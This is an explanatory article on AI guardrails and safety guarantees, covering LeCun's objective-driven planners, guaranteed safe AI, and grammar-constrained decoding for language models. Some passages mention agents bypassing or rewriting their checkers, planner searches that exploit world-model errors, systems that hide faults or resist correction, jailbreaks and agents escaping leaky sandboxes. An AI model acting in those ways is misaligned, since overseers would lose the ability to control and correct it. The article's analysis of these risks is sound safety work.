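# Guardrail guarantees for AI: can hard-coded limits on answers and actions ensure safety?

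## What a guardrail is and what a guarantee says

A guardrail, in artificial intelligence, is an explicit rule about what a system may output or do, together with the mechanism that enforces it. An airline might let a software assistant handle bookings by chat but never let it cancel a flight the passenger has already flown. A factory might let a robot arm work beside people but require it to stay at least half a metre away from them. In both cases, the engineers supplement the system's training with a mechanism that checks its choices before they take effect.

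Such a check can support a guarantee, a statement that a named property holds in every case covered by stated assumptions. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and the company AMI Labs, holds that designers can make AI safe by building in enough rules of this sort that a system can act only towards the goals people give it and only within its guardrails (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*). Critics answer that such a design does not solve the technical problem of alignment, which is getting a system to pursue what people intend. One essay makes this criticism in its title, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

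### The parts of a guardrail

The airline example comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare systems. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied an assistant that serves simulated airline customers. The assistant runs on a language model, which is trained to produce text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. A language model becomes an agent when the software around it lets it choose actions in a loop, with each result feeding into the next choice. Many of those actions are tool calls, which are structured requests that ordinary software carries out, such as "cancel ticket" with a ticket number. In the factory, the corresponding component is the robot controller, a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second.

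In the benchmark as released, the rule about flown flights appeared only in the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives. The cancellation tool did not check anything, so if the model overlooked the rule, the tool cancelled the flight.

Turning the instruction into a guardrail starts with a *specification*, an exact, checkable statement of what the guardrail requires or forbids. "Never cancel a flown flight" is unclear about a return ticket when the passenger has used only the outward half. The benchmark's rule forbids cancelling a trip if the passenger has flown any part of it, which a program can check: for every segment *s* of the booking, flown(*s*) must be false. For the robot arm, the specification might be *d*(*t*) ≥ 0.5 m at every time *t*, where *d* is the shortest distance between the arm and any person. Some rules are hard to specify this way. The same airline policy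 forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and as Hong and colleagues point out, something still has to judge what counts as an explicit request.

The *checker* compares each proposed output or action with the specification and passes or rejects it. *Enforcement* blocks anything the checker has not passed, such as a tool call to the booking database or a command to the motors. The *fallback* is the action that replaces a rejected one. In the airline experiments, a blocked call returned an error message naming the broken requirement, and the agent could then try something else. A robot arm would more likely brake and stay still.

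### Where a guardrail can act

Guardrails can act at four points between a system's input and its effect on the world.

| Where it acts | What the checker examines | Example of a rule | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner's objective | The predicted results of each candidate plan | Discard any path that brings the arm within half a metre of a person | Stay put and plan again |
| A language model's answers | The text, before the customer sees it | Reply only from a fixed list of approved answers | A standard refusal |
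| An agent's tool calls | The name and arguments of each call | Refuse to cancel a booking with a flown segment | An error message to the agent |
| A robot's motion | The next motor command and the current distance | Block any command that would bring the arm too close | Braking |

The four places differ in how much the checker has to predict. It can judge a cancellation using only facts already in the airline's database. To judge a plan, it must use a world model, the system's representation of its surroundings, to predict what an action will lead to. A guardrail inside a planner can therefore be no better than those predictions.

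This is where LeCun's proposal puts its guardrails. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, described a planner that searches for a sequence of actions to complete a task "subject to safety guardrails". The slides say that guardrail objectives implement safety constraints, yet one of the diagrams labels the same items "guardrail costs" and sets them beside a "task cost". The choice of word matters a good deal. A hard constraint is a condition that every chosen action must meet, whatever it costs the task. A penalty is a cost added for breaking the rule, which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh. Write *C*(*a*) for the time that path *a* takes and *d*(*a*) for its smallest distance from a person, in metres:

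- hard constraint: minimise *C*(*a*) subject to *d*(*a*) ≥ 0.5
- penalty: minimise *C*(*a*) + λ · max(0, 0.5 − *d*(*a*))

Suppose a short path takes 4 seconds and passes 0.4 metres from a worker, while a longer one takes 7 seconds and stays 0.6 metres away. With λ set at 10 seconds per metre, the short path's 0.1-metre breach adds 1 second to its score. It scores 5 against 7, so the planner chooses it and sends the arm too close to the worker. With λ at 50, the short path scores 9 and the planner chooses the longer one. The hard constraint rules out the short path entirely, so if something blocks the longer one, the planner must use the fallback. A penalty can therefore support a guarantee only if engineers can show that the penalty for any breach is always at least as large as the time the breach saves.

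### The form of a guarantee

Every guarantee has the form "if assumptions *A* hold, then property *P* holds in every case." In symbols, for all *x*, *A*(*x*) ⇒ *P*(*x*), where *x* ranges over everything that could happen, such as every conversation a customer might start. For the airline, *A* would be the assumptions that the database correctly records which segments passengers have flown and that every cancellation goes through a working checker. *P* would be the property that no cancellation touches a booking with a flown segment. *A* includes no assumptions about the language model, so the guarantee holds even if the model misreads the rule or a customer talks it into ignoring the rule.

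The most ambitious version of the idea is in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which calls for AI systems with a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof. Ideally, the proof shows that the system meets the specification for all inputs, relative to the world model, but the paper also accepts a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses a similar definition, which includes systems that meet their specification with a probability that developers can guarantee.

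A measured failure rate is a different kind of statement from a guarantee. In the airline tests, which comprised 50 tasks, an agent running on GPT-4o broke at least one checkable requirement in 52% of runs when the rules were only in the prompt. With the newer GPT-5, the rate was 20%, with a further 10% of runs that Hong and colleagues could not classify. With guardrails they report 0%, because the checkers reject every call that breaks a coded rule. As long as the assumptions hold, this result extends to tasks and customers outside the tests, but it covers only the rules that the researchers wrote into the checkers.

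Testing can also support a bound on future failures, though a weaker one. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without needing help, from which one might conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. Even that conclusion is generous, because a vehicle that averages one failure per million miles would still drive a million miles without failing about 37% of the time, if its failures are independent. The inference also assumes that future roads resemble the test roads, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around such vehicles as they get used to them. Their other example is ChatGPT, whose restrictions users got around within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. For some programs, exhaustive testing is infeasible. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport,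 1977) makes this point about processes that run side by side, because their steps can interleave in an enormous number of orders.

The airline's guarantee depends on the checker being a symbolic guardrail, a rule enforced by ordinary program code, whose behaviour engineers can reason about exactly. A learned guardrail is a trained model that judges outputs or actions, such as a second language model that reads the agent's messages and flags unsafe ones. It can judge tone or intent, which ordinary code cannot, but it makes errors, and a low measured error rate is not a guarantee. Many practical systems combine the two. The arm's distance check is plain arithmetic, but the distance may come from a camera system trained to recognise people. *A* must then include the assumption that the camera system detects everyone in range.

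### "Never" and "eventually"

Lamport also sorted the properties one might want to prove about a program into two kinds. A safety property states that something will never happen, such as the arm coming within half a metre of a person. A liveness property states that something must eventually happen, such as the assistant answering every customer. The technical term "safety" is narrower than the everyday word. "The assistant never uses a semicolon" is a safety property, even though a semicolon would harm no one. Dalrymple and colleagues say they use "safety" in a broader sense.

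The distinction matters to guardrails because a breach of "never" happens at an identifiable moment. A promise to answer "eventually" has no such moment, since a customer who has waited an hour may still get an answer in the next minute. Adding a deadline makes the promise a safety property, because "answers within ten minutes" is breached if the tenth minute ends without an answer.

Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a checker that watches a system step by step and halts it before a breach can enforce only safety properties. His example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The checker has to remember only whether the program has read a file. It allows every step until the program reads one, and after that it halts the program only if the program tries to send a message. The result is essentially the same if the checker replaces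 the forbidden step with an acceptable one instead of halting the program, though a checker that can also insert or suppress actions freely can enforce somewhat more. The checker can catch a violation without predicting later steps, but a run without violations never proves that the program will always obey the rule. Pérez-Acle (2026) makes this limit precise in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*.

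Safety properties are therefore easy to satisfy by doing nothing. A robot arm that is switched off does not break a minimum-distance rule by moving, and an assistant that refuses every request never cancels a flight that has already been flown. Schneider observes that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original, and that the strictest rule permits no execution at all. A claim that the system still does its job needs separate evidence.

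A checker also cannot enforce some safety properties because they depend on events it cannot prevent. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource, since time keeps passing even if the checker halts the program. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, account for this by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. The robot arm's guardrail controls the motors but can only observe the person, who can walk into a stationary arm. The guardrail alone therefore cannot guarantee that the distance never falls below half a metre. The guarantee must either cover only the arm's own motion or include an assumption about how fast people approach.

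### Three ways a guarantee can disappoint

A sound guarantee can still end in an injured worker or a wrongly cancelled ticket.

The assumptions may be false. The database may record a departure twenty minutes late, or the arm's brakes may be worn, so that the arm travels further before it stops. The proof is still valid in such cases, but it no longer applies, and *P* may or may not hold. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to critics of world models that any safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that could be mistaken, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is fair, but writing an assumption down does not make it true, and small errors accumulate. They calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound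 is about 90% for 100 steps and below 1% for 5,000. The true probability may be much higher, but the proof does not establish that.

The property may be too narrow to capture what people meant by safe. Keeping people half a metre from the arm may not protect them if the arm is holding a long knife and the specification measures distance only from the arm. The Decoder reports that LeCun's examples of guardrails include not swinging an arm when people are nearby, "especially if you're holding a kitchen knife". Each word of that rule would need an exact counterpart in the specification. Similarly, the airline's rule about flown segments would let one customer cancel another's ticket unless a further check compared the customer with the name on the booking. It may be impossible to specify broad properties in a way that fully matches what people mean. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that certifying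 that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed model of the world in which people act on the advice, and that people would still disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

Enforcement may fail because an action bypasses the checker or because the checker is faulty. In computer security, complete mediation means that every action with an outside effect passes through the checker. An airline violates this condition if it guards the agent's cancellation tool but also gives the agent an unguarded tool that can edit the database directly. The checker must also be isolated from the agent. If the agent can rewrite the checker's code or memory, the checker's decisions can't be trusted. Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels" of a system, and that whoever writes the rule has to find them all.

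Strictly speaking, working enforcement is one more assumption in *A*, but it deserves separate treatment because the remedy is different. Engineers can redesign a checker, whereas they can only measure a worn brake or a running worker and leave a margin. Whether a failure counts as bypassed enforcement or as a property that was too narrow depends on the wording of the specification. Suppose the second tool cancels a flown flight. If the specification is "no cancellation of a flown flight", the action has bypassed the enforcement. If it is only "the cancellation tool never runs on a flown flight", the guardrail has worked as specified, and the passenger has lost the booking because the property was too narrow.

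## Planners that choose only actions predicted to be safe

A planner compares sequences of actions before carrying any of them out, so it can discard those it predicts to be dangerous. LeCun's case for safe AI rests on this ability, and he calls his design *objective-driven AI*.

LeCun presents the design as a replacement for language models, which produce an answer piece by piece without searching. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2023), slides for a talk at MIT, he argued that if each piece has a probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* pieces is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 0.1%, an answer of a thousand pieces would be correct about 37% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later piece repairs an earlier one. Both assumptions look wrong for current models, so the case for planning has to rest on other arguments.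 LeCun now accepts that AI can prove mathematical theorems, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), and a long proof would be nearly impossible if errors compounded in this way.

### The planning cycle

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) gives the fullest description of these planners. Here is how its cycle works for a robot arm that must carry a box past a worker.

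1. **Perception.** An encoder turns the camera images into a representation of the current state, *s*[0]. This is a list of numbers shaped by training, with no labelled entry such as "worker, 1.2 metres away".
2. **Proposal.** A module called the actor proposes a sequence of movements, *a*[0] to *a*[*T*].
3. **Simulation.** The world model predicts the state after each movement from the state before it: *s*[*t*+1] = Pred(*s*[*t*], *a*[*t*]).
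4. **Evaluation.** The cost module gives every predicted state a number, *C*(*s*[*t*]), and adds these up.
5. **Search.** The actor changes the movements to lower the total and tries again. If the modules are differentiable, it can calculate how a small change in each movement would alter the total, and adjust all of them at once.
6. **Action.** The arm carries out the first movement, or the first few. Then the cameras take new images and the cycle starts again.

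Control engineers call this model-predictive control. LeCun says they have used models to predict the effects of actions since the 1950s; his proposal differs in that the system learns its world model and part of its cost function from data. Replanning after each movement helps with safety because the next plan starts from the worker's new position, but it does not help if the first movement hits the worker.

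The guardrails are in the cost module, which computes a weighted sum:

*C*(*s*) = Σ *uᵢ* · *ICᵢ*(*s*) + Σ *vⱼ* · *TCⱼ*(*s*)

The *IC* terms are intrinsic costs, which engineers hard-wire. LeCun's examples include high costs for being near a fire and for wielding dangerous tools. *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary that his employer, Meta AI, published four months before the paper, also lists "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints". The *TC* terms come from a critic, a trained module that estimates intrinsic costs further in the future. LeCun writes that neither learning nor outside modification may change the intrinsic costs, since the system could otherwise drift towards bad behaviour.

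Even when the terms are hard-wired, their influence can change, because another module, the configurator, adjusts the weights *uᵢ* and *vⱼ* for each task. In the earlier example of two paths past a worker, lowering the penalty weight from 50 to 10 for an urgent delivery would send the arm too close to the worker, even though the hard-wired term stayed the same. Engineers would also have to fix the weights on safety terms, or at least set minimum values for them.

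Planning is slow, so LeCun also describes a second mode, in which the system trains a policy, *a* = *A*(*s*), to imitate the planner's choices and then acts on the policy's output directly, without consulting the world model or the cost function. A guardrail that exists only in the planner's objective does not check these fast actions, so complete mediation fails. The policy may well have learned safe habits from the planner, but those habits have an error rate, like anything else it has learned. Restoring the guardrail would require a check on every fast action, which would use up some of the time that the second mode saves.

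### From "minimise" to "subject to"

By July 2023 LeCun was calling the hard-wired terms guardrail objectives. The MIT slides define them as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety" and pair them with a task objective, which measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. The planner applies the guardrails to every predicted state, so a plan that sweeps through the worker's position is penalized even if it ends safely. The planner then looks for the sequence of actions that "minimizes the objectives".

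LeCun proposed the same arrangement for a chat assistant. A planner would search for the abstract representation of an answer with the lowest total cost, including guardrail costs for things like toxicity and factual errors, and a language model would then put it into words. He wrote that minimising costs gives guarantees. But a successful search guarantees only that no other candidate has a lower total. The guardrail costs in that total may still be above zero, and the language model may not word the answer faithfully.

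LeCun had claimed that guardrail objectives can make systems safe. In *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard that March, he went further and claimed that they can make systems "safe by construction". He was more cautious in an interview from around the same time, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. There he gave "obey humans" as an example of a guardrail, with an exception for orders that would hurt other people. Asked about unintended consequences, he said that of course there could be some, that nobody would have a mathematical proof that the system was safe, and that engineers would correct the guardrails whenever a system did something unexpected.

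The two statements are compatible only if "by construction" means that the system is built to pursue its written objectives. People still find out by trial and correction whether those objectives keep anyone safe. That may be a sensible way to engineer a product, but it does not guarantee safety in the sense used here.

In August 2025 LeCun changed his wording, describing a system's actions as "subject to guardrails" in a LinkedIn post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*. He was replying to Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion of giving AI something like a parent's instincts, which LeCun called a simplified version of his own idea. He considered two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy, and also wanted many simple ones, such as not running people over.

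AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded after leaving Meta, uses the same wording on its website. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun asked how anyone could make sure that a system would act safely if it could not predict the consequences of its actions, according to Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. 金融界 reported that he said at the same event that future objective-driven systems would evaluate safety constraints before acting, and that he considered this an engineering problem, though not a simple one. He also sees an engineering problem in this year's incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. He blamed them on "leaky" sandboxes when he spoke to Forlini (2026), for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

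The 2023 wording describes penalties, while the later wording describes a hard constraint. LeCun still mixed the two in his 2026 lecture at Brown, so the phrasing may have changed but not the design. A builder has to pick one, and someone could get hurt as a result of that choice.

### One pair of plans under both rules

Suppose plan A has a task cost of 2 and a 5% chance of injuring someone, while plan B has a task cost of 4 and no risk. The table compares a penalty of 10 times the probability of harm, a penalty of 50 times that probability, and a hard limit of 1% on that probability. The last row shows the result when the world model underestimates plan A's risk.

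| Plan | Task cost | Predicted chance of harm | Score, penalty 10 | Score, penalty 50 | Within the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5% | 2.5 | 4.5 | No |
| B | 4 | 0% | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| A, with the risk underestimated | 2 | 0.5% | 2.05 | 2.25 | Yes |

When the prediction is right, the planner with the smaller penalty chooses A, which scores 2.5 against 4 for B. The penalty has to exceed 40 before the planner chooses B, and that threshold depends on how much time or money A saves. If A saved 20 units instead of 2, the threshold would be 400. The hard limit rules out A however much it saves, which is the reason to prefer the "subject to" form.

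When the model puts the risk at 0.5%, the hard limit allows A as well. The planner then picks A because it is cheaper, and the true chance of injury is still 5%. A limit on predicted harm limits actual harm only if engineers know how far off the prediction might be. If they could prove that the model never understates a risk by more than a factor of ten, they could require a predicted risk below 0.1%, and the planner would reject A again, but the guarantee would depend on that proof.

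Even if the limit on each plan's risk is accurate, the risk adds up over many plans. A robot that carries out 100 plans, each with an independent 1% chance of harm, has about a 63% chance of harming someone at least once. Engineers therefore have to limit the total risk over the robot's working life and divide that limit among its plans.

Safety also depends on how the planner estimates risk. LeCun proposes giving the world model latent variables, which are extra inputs that represent whatever is unknown to the system, such as whether the worker is about to turn round. The planner can sample values for these variables or sweep through a whole set, and it can plan for the average case or the worst. If it samples 20 futures for plan A, there is about a 36% chance that none of them will include an injury. Sweeping through a complete set would reveal the injury, but a planner that used the worst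 case across that set would hardly move, because for almost any movement near a person there is some conceivable future in which that person stumbles into the arm.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose proving that a plan is safe rather than relying on the planner's own estimate. Their world model and specification resemble LeCun's world model and guardrails. A separate verifier produces the proof. LeCun's diagrams have no verifier, so the only evidence in them that a plan is acceptable is the score the planner has been trying to improve.

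Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every potential future effect that is relevant to the specification, though it need not describe the world completely. Where feasible, it should also *over-approximate* these effects by predicting a range wide enough to include everything that could happen. A model for the robot arm might assume only that the worker moves at 2 metres per second at most, without predicting where the worker will walk. In half a second the worker could be anywhere within 1 metre of the present position, so an arm that must stay half a metre from people has to keep 1.5 metres from that position for the next half-second. Every plan that passes the check is safe as long as the worker doesn't exceed the assumed speed, but the arm also refuses many plans that would have turned out fine.

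Their definition of a guaranteed safe AI system allows several grades of assurance. The strongest is a full proof. An upper bound on the probability of a violation is weaker, though engineers can still use it to set a limit like the 1% above. An asymptotic guarantee is weaker still. It describes what the result would approach if the computation ran forever, and may be of little use for a verifier that stops after ten seconds. The definition also allows "other comparable assurance", and people could disagree about what qualifies.

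Whether the guarantee relies on one world model or several also matters. Suppose engineers have two models of the worker. In one, the worker hears the arm and steps back, so plan A is harmless. In the other, the worker is wearing ear protection, and plan A has a 5% chance of causing an injury. If the engineers give the first model 90% of the weight and the second 10%, the average risk is 0.5%, which is within the limit. If they require the plan to meet the limit in both models, it fails. The definition permits a single model, a set or a distribution, so one system that meets it could accept plan A while another rejects it.

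In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a programme led by Dalrymple, to develop the mathematical and software tools this approach needs. The programme is based on the premise that proofs about AI systems acting in the physical world are worth pursuing. Judging by the Fridman interview, LeCun does not expect such proofs.

### Who writes the guardrails

*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that LeCun's design may lead to AI that is controllable and even kind, but only if somebody solves the main difficulty, a hard technical problem about what goes into the intrinsic cost module.

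The two guardrails LeCun calls essential, submission to humans and empathy, both still need a lot of work. For submission, engineers have to decide what the arm does when two workers give it opposite orders. LeCun's exception for orders that hurt others requires a prediction of who will be hurt, and also a threshold, since he added that the exception applies "within limits". Empathy is even harder to build. The 2022 paper suggests that a robot could find human pain unpleasant, but ordinary code can't recognise pain in a face, so engineers would have to train a recogniser, freeze it and install it as an intrinsic cost. Freezing it would meet the requirement that the term never changes, but would also make the recogniser's mistakes permanent.

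One of LeCun's two answers, given in the slides, compares the problem to making laws, which are objectives that societies already write for people and for "superhuman entities". The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because courts interpret a badly worded law after the event and in light of its purpose, while a planner applies a badly written cost function exactly as written, thousands of times a second. Its search can find plans that satisfy the function as written but defeat its purpose.

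LeCun's other answer, in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, is that nobody has to get the guardrails right the first time. He argues that engineers made jet engines safe by refining them over decades, not by applying a general principle. He expects AI to advance gradually too, through systems about as clever as a cat, with people fixing the guardrails as they go. He calls it ridiculous to think that a slight error would be fatal. This is the main point of disagreement. LeCun is surely right about a warehouse robot, since the engineers can switch it off, find the fault and change its cost function. His argument gets weaker as systems become able to hide a fault or resist correction, because people can fix a failure only if they notice it and still have control afterwards. He replies that well-behaved AI systems would stop a rogue one, but somebody must first have written good guardrails for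 the well-behaved systems.

### What a predicted state says about a person

A rule about people works only if something in the predicted state stands for a person. This requirement is awkward for LeCun's world models, which use the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) to predict an abstract representation of what comes next instead of the next image itself. The reason for this design, discussed in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), is that a video contains far more detail than anyone could predict, so the system should learn a representation that leaves out the unpredictable part.

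According to Meta AI, the representation is trained to carry as much information as possible about the input while also being easy to predict, so the encoder may drop whatever is difficult to predict. This helps with prediction but is risky for guardrails. None of the training criteria gives people priority over, say, the texture of the floor, so the encoder could drop the sudden movement of a worker's hand, which is difficult to predict and is what a guardrail most needs to detect.

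So a guardrail on distance needs an extra trained component that uses the list of numbers to estimate how far away the nearest person is. Errors in that estimate become errors in the guardrail, as they do with a camera system that recognises people.

Hard-wiring does not solve this and may introduce a new fault, because the intrinsic cost stays fixed while the encoder and the world model keep learning. Suppose the cost penalises states in which the 40th number is high, because a high value meant a person was near when the cost was installed. After further training, that information may be spread over several other numbers, and the unchanged cost function would no longer measure distance to people.

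The training criteria also reward keeping information, latent variables can stand for what the encoder dropped, and the configurator can prime perception to pick out whatever matters for the task. These mechanisms could work. Engineers could also freeze the encoder together with the cost, or give the guardrail its own sensor so that it bypasses the learned representation. How well any of these arrangements works has to be measured, and tests of robot controllers have produced some figures on perception errors.

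### Errors that search finds

Errors in the world model do more damage in a planner than their frequency suggests. Suppose 1,000 variants of plan A all score better than plan B on the planner's objective, and all have a true risk of 5%. The world model judges 995 of them correctly but puts the risk of the other five below 1%. The hard limit removes the 995, and the planner picks the best-scoring of the remaining five. The robot therefore carries out a plan with a 5% risk, even though the world model was right about 99.5% of the variants.

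A larger search makes this worse, because it gives the planner more chances to come across a mistaken prediction. A search that follows the gradient of the cost can be worse still, because it moves towards whatever lowers the predicted cost, whether the harm is really lower or only predicted to be. Errors also accumulate over the steps of a long plan. If the errors are independent, they accumulate by the same formula that LeCun uses to argue against language models. Replanning after each movement limits the damage when the harm shows up late enough for the planner to correct its course.

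In both sets of slides, LeCun lists "planning with inaccurate world models" among the problems to solve, with a note about preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space. The natural remedy is a model that also predicts how reliable its predictions are, so that the planner can avoid plans with unreliable predictions. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that future systems should have this ability, but he wants them to use it to learn. If a system is unsure what an action will do, he says, it should take the action, observe the result and correct its model. He compares this to infants throwing their toys off a highchair.

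For a guardrail, uncertainty about an action's result has to count against taking it, as when a robot is near a worker. The 2022 paper includes curiosity among the possible intrinsic drives, so the same cost module might have to favor uncertain outcomes for learning and penalize them for safety. Engineers could separate the two, for example by letting the robot experiment only in simulation or in an empty room. The estimate of reliability is also learned, so the unsafe plans that pass the guardrail will tend to be those whose predictions are wrong but rated reliable.

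Over-approximation is a better answer when someone can defend a bound on the possible outcomes, such as a maximum walking speed or the braking distance of a robot arm. If the predicted range includes every possible outcome, no plan that passes the check can break the specification, however hard the planner searches. This guarantee is the main advantage of Dalrymple and colleagues' approach over a well-tuned penalty. Nobody has a comparable bound for how a person will react to an insult, or for what "empathy" requires in a hospital ward. The guardrails that LeCun regards as the most important are therefore the hardest to prove anything about.

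### What researchers have built

Planning with a hand-written model is old and well tested. Guardrails inside a planner that uses a learned, abstract world model are much newer. When Meta AI presented the architecture in 2022, it listed building and training the configurator among the unsolved problems and warned that the research came "with no guarantees of success".

Most of the experiments in the 2024 Harvard slides test perception, specifically how well JEPA models recognise objects in images and actions in video. The JEPA models often score better than models that reconstruct every pixel. For planning, LeCun listed training a hierarchical model on "toy planning problems" as work in progress. Neither the Harvard slides nor the MIT slides report a trial that counted how often a robot broke its planner's guardrail. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, LeCun estimated that getting all the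 parts to work together would take at least a decade and probably much longer.

News reports from 2026 reach similar conclusions but give little detail. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that new papers from LeCun's circle showed that current world models are still brittle. In October, 金融界 wrote that the technology was still under development and had not yet been shown to predict reliably or plan autonomously in complex real environments.

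To test a guardrail convincingly, testers would need to let the planner search at full strength, have a robot carry out the chosen plans around crash-test dummies, and compare the actual rate of harm with the predicted rate. A world model's accuracy on recorded video or randomly chosen actions is weak evidence that the guardrail works, because the planner does not choose at random. In the example with 1,000 variants, the model would have scored 99.5% on a random sample.

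## Limits on what a language model may answer

A planner's guardrail depends on predictions about the world, but a guardrail on answers can avoid them if its rule concerns only the text, because the checker can inspect the whole text. For example, a simple comparison can check whether a reply is one of forty permitted messages. Whether a reply does harm, however, depends on who reads it and what they do next. Engineers use limits that vary widely in strictness, and the loosest depend on a judgement about harm.

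### Prewritten answers and fixed lists

Under the strictest limit, an assistant can send only messages that a person wrote in advance. Suppose an airline's assistant has forty such messages. The model reads what a customer wrote and picks a number from 1 to 40, and ordinary code sends the message with that number. The airline can be certain that the assistant will send customers only sentences its staff approved, and the staff can review all forty messages in an afternoon. But this limit doesn't guarantee that the model picks the right message. A customer with a missed connection may get the message about lost luggage, and an approved message may be out of date.

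Templates are slightly more flexible than fixed answers because they leave blanks, as in "Your flight leaves from gate __". If code fills the blank from the airport's database, the answer is as accurate as the database. If the model fills it, the guarantee covers only the fixed words.

A fixed answer set lets the model write the reply itself but permits only a few replies, such as "yes" and "no". Engineers can enforce this by masking tokens, the units a language model produces one at a time, which are often words or parts of words. Before producing each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Masking sets the probabilities of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one.

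Suppose a customer asks whether a ticket is refundable, and the model gives "yes" 0.30, "no" 0.20 and "maybe" 0.50. If only "yes" and "no" are legal, their total is 0.50, and the new probabilities are:

- yes: 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60
- no: 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40

The assistant now cannot answer "maybe", whatever the customer writes and however badly the model's training went. This guarantees the form of the answer, but the assistant may still say "yes" when the ticket is non-refundable. Masking also hides the model's uncertainty, because the customer sees only "yes" or "no" even though half of the probability was on "maybe". The odds of "yes" to "no" would be the same if the model had given them probabilities of only 0.003 and 0.002. Engineers can add "I don't know" to the permitted answers, or pass the question to a person when the permitted answers had little total probability before masking. Neither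 measure helps when the model gives a wrong answer high probability.

### Grammars and schemas

Many programs need a longer reply with a fixed structure, such as a database query or a form. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which texts are legal. A schema lists the fields of a form and the kind of value each may hold. Schemas also define the format of agents' tool calls, but the values in those calls need further checks.

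Grammar-constrained decoding enforces a grammar while the model writes. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses an incremental parser, a program that reads the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next. The method needs no retraining, but it needs the model's probabilities at every step, which services such as OpenAI's did not expose at the time. The masking tools XGrammar and Outlines now come with software that companies use to run language models.

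*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) gives the exact rule: the checker masks a token if no possible completion of the resulting text would satisfy the constraint. If *V* is the set of tokens that leave at least one legal completion, and *p* is the model's own probability for the next token, the masked probability *q* is:

- *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / Σ *p*(*t*), summed over all *t* in *V*, if *x* is in *V*
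- *q*(*x*) = 0 otherwise

Most of the programming difficulty arises because grammars and models divide text differently. A grammar may treat "refundable" as one word while the model writes it as two tokens, "refund" and "able", and a single token may contain the end of one field and the start of the next. The guarantee therefore depends on a correct parser and a correct translation between tokens and grammar, but not on the model's judgement. Speed is largely no longer an obstacle, since the method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) runs almost as fast as unconstrained writing, after some preparation for each grammar and vocabulary.

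Masking ensures that the model can always still complete the form in a way the schema allows, which is a safety property, but it doesn't ensure that the model will complete it, which is a liveness property. If the schema has a comment field of unlimited length, the model may keep writing until it reaches the service's length limit, and the receiving program gets an incomplete form. Engineers can cap the length of each field and reject any reply that the service's limit cuts off.

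### Legal texts with the wrong odds

In longer texts, masking can also change how often the model gives each legal answer. Suppose the model starts 90% of its texts with A and 10% with C. It writes a legal ending 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after C.

| First token | Model's own probability | Chance of a legal ending | Both together | Share among legal texts | Share with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
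| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 9% | 90% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 9% | 91% | 10% |

If the model wrote freely and someone discarded the illegal texts, 91% of the remaining texts would start with C. With step-by-step masking, 90% of texts start with A. The checker masks neither token because each has at least one legal completion. Once the model has written A, the mask forces it into an ending it would otherwise have produced one time in a hundred.

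How much this matters depends on why legal endings after A are so rare. Suppose the first token records a decision on a refund claim. If the model tends to add a stray comma after A, masking removes the comma and keeps the decision, and 90% may be the better figure. If nothing sensible that follows A fits the form, masking still produces a reply that the parser accepts, but with a poor decision or a made-up reason.

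*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distortion with strings of five binary digits. The grammar permits 00000 and all sixteen strings that start with 1. A model that assigns every string equal probability should produce each of the seventeen legal strings 1/17 of the time. With masking, it produces 00000 half the time, because it picks 0 as the first digit half the time and the mask then forces every remaining digit to be 0.

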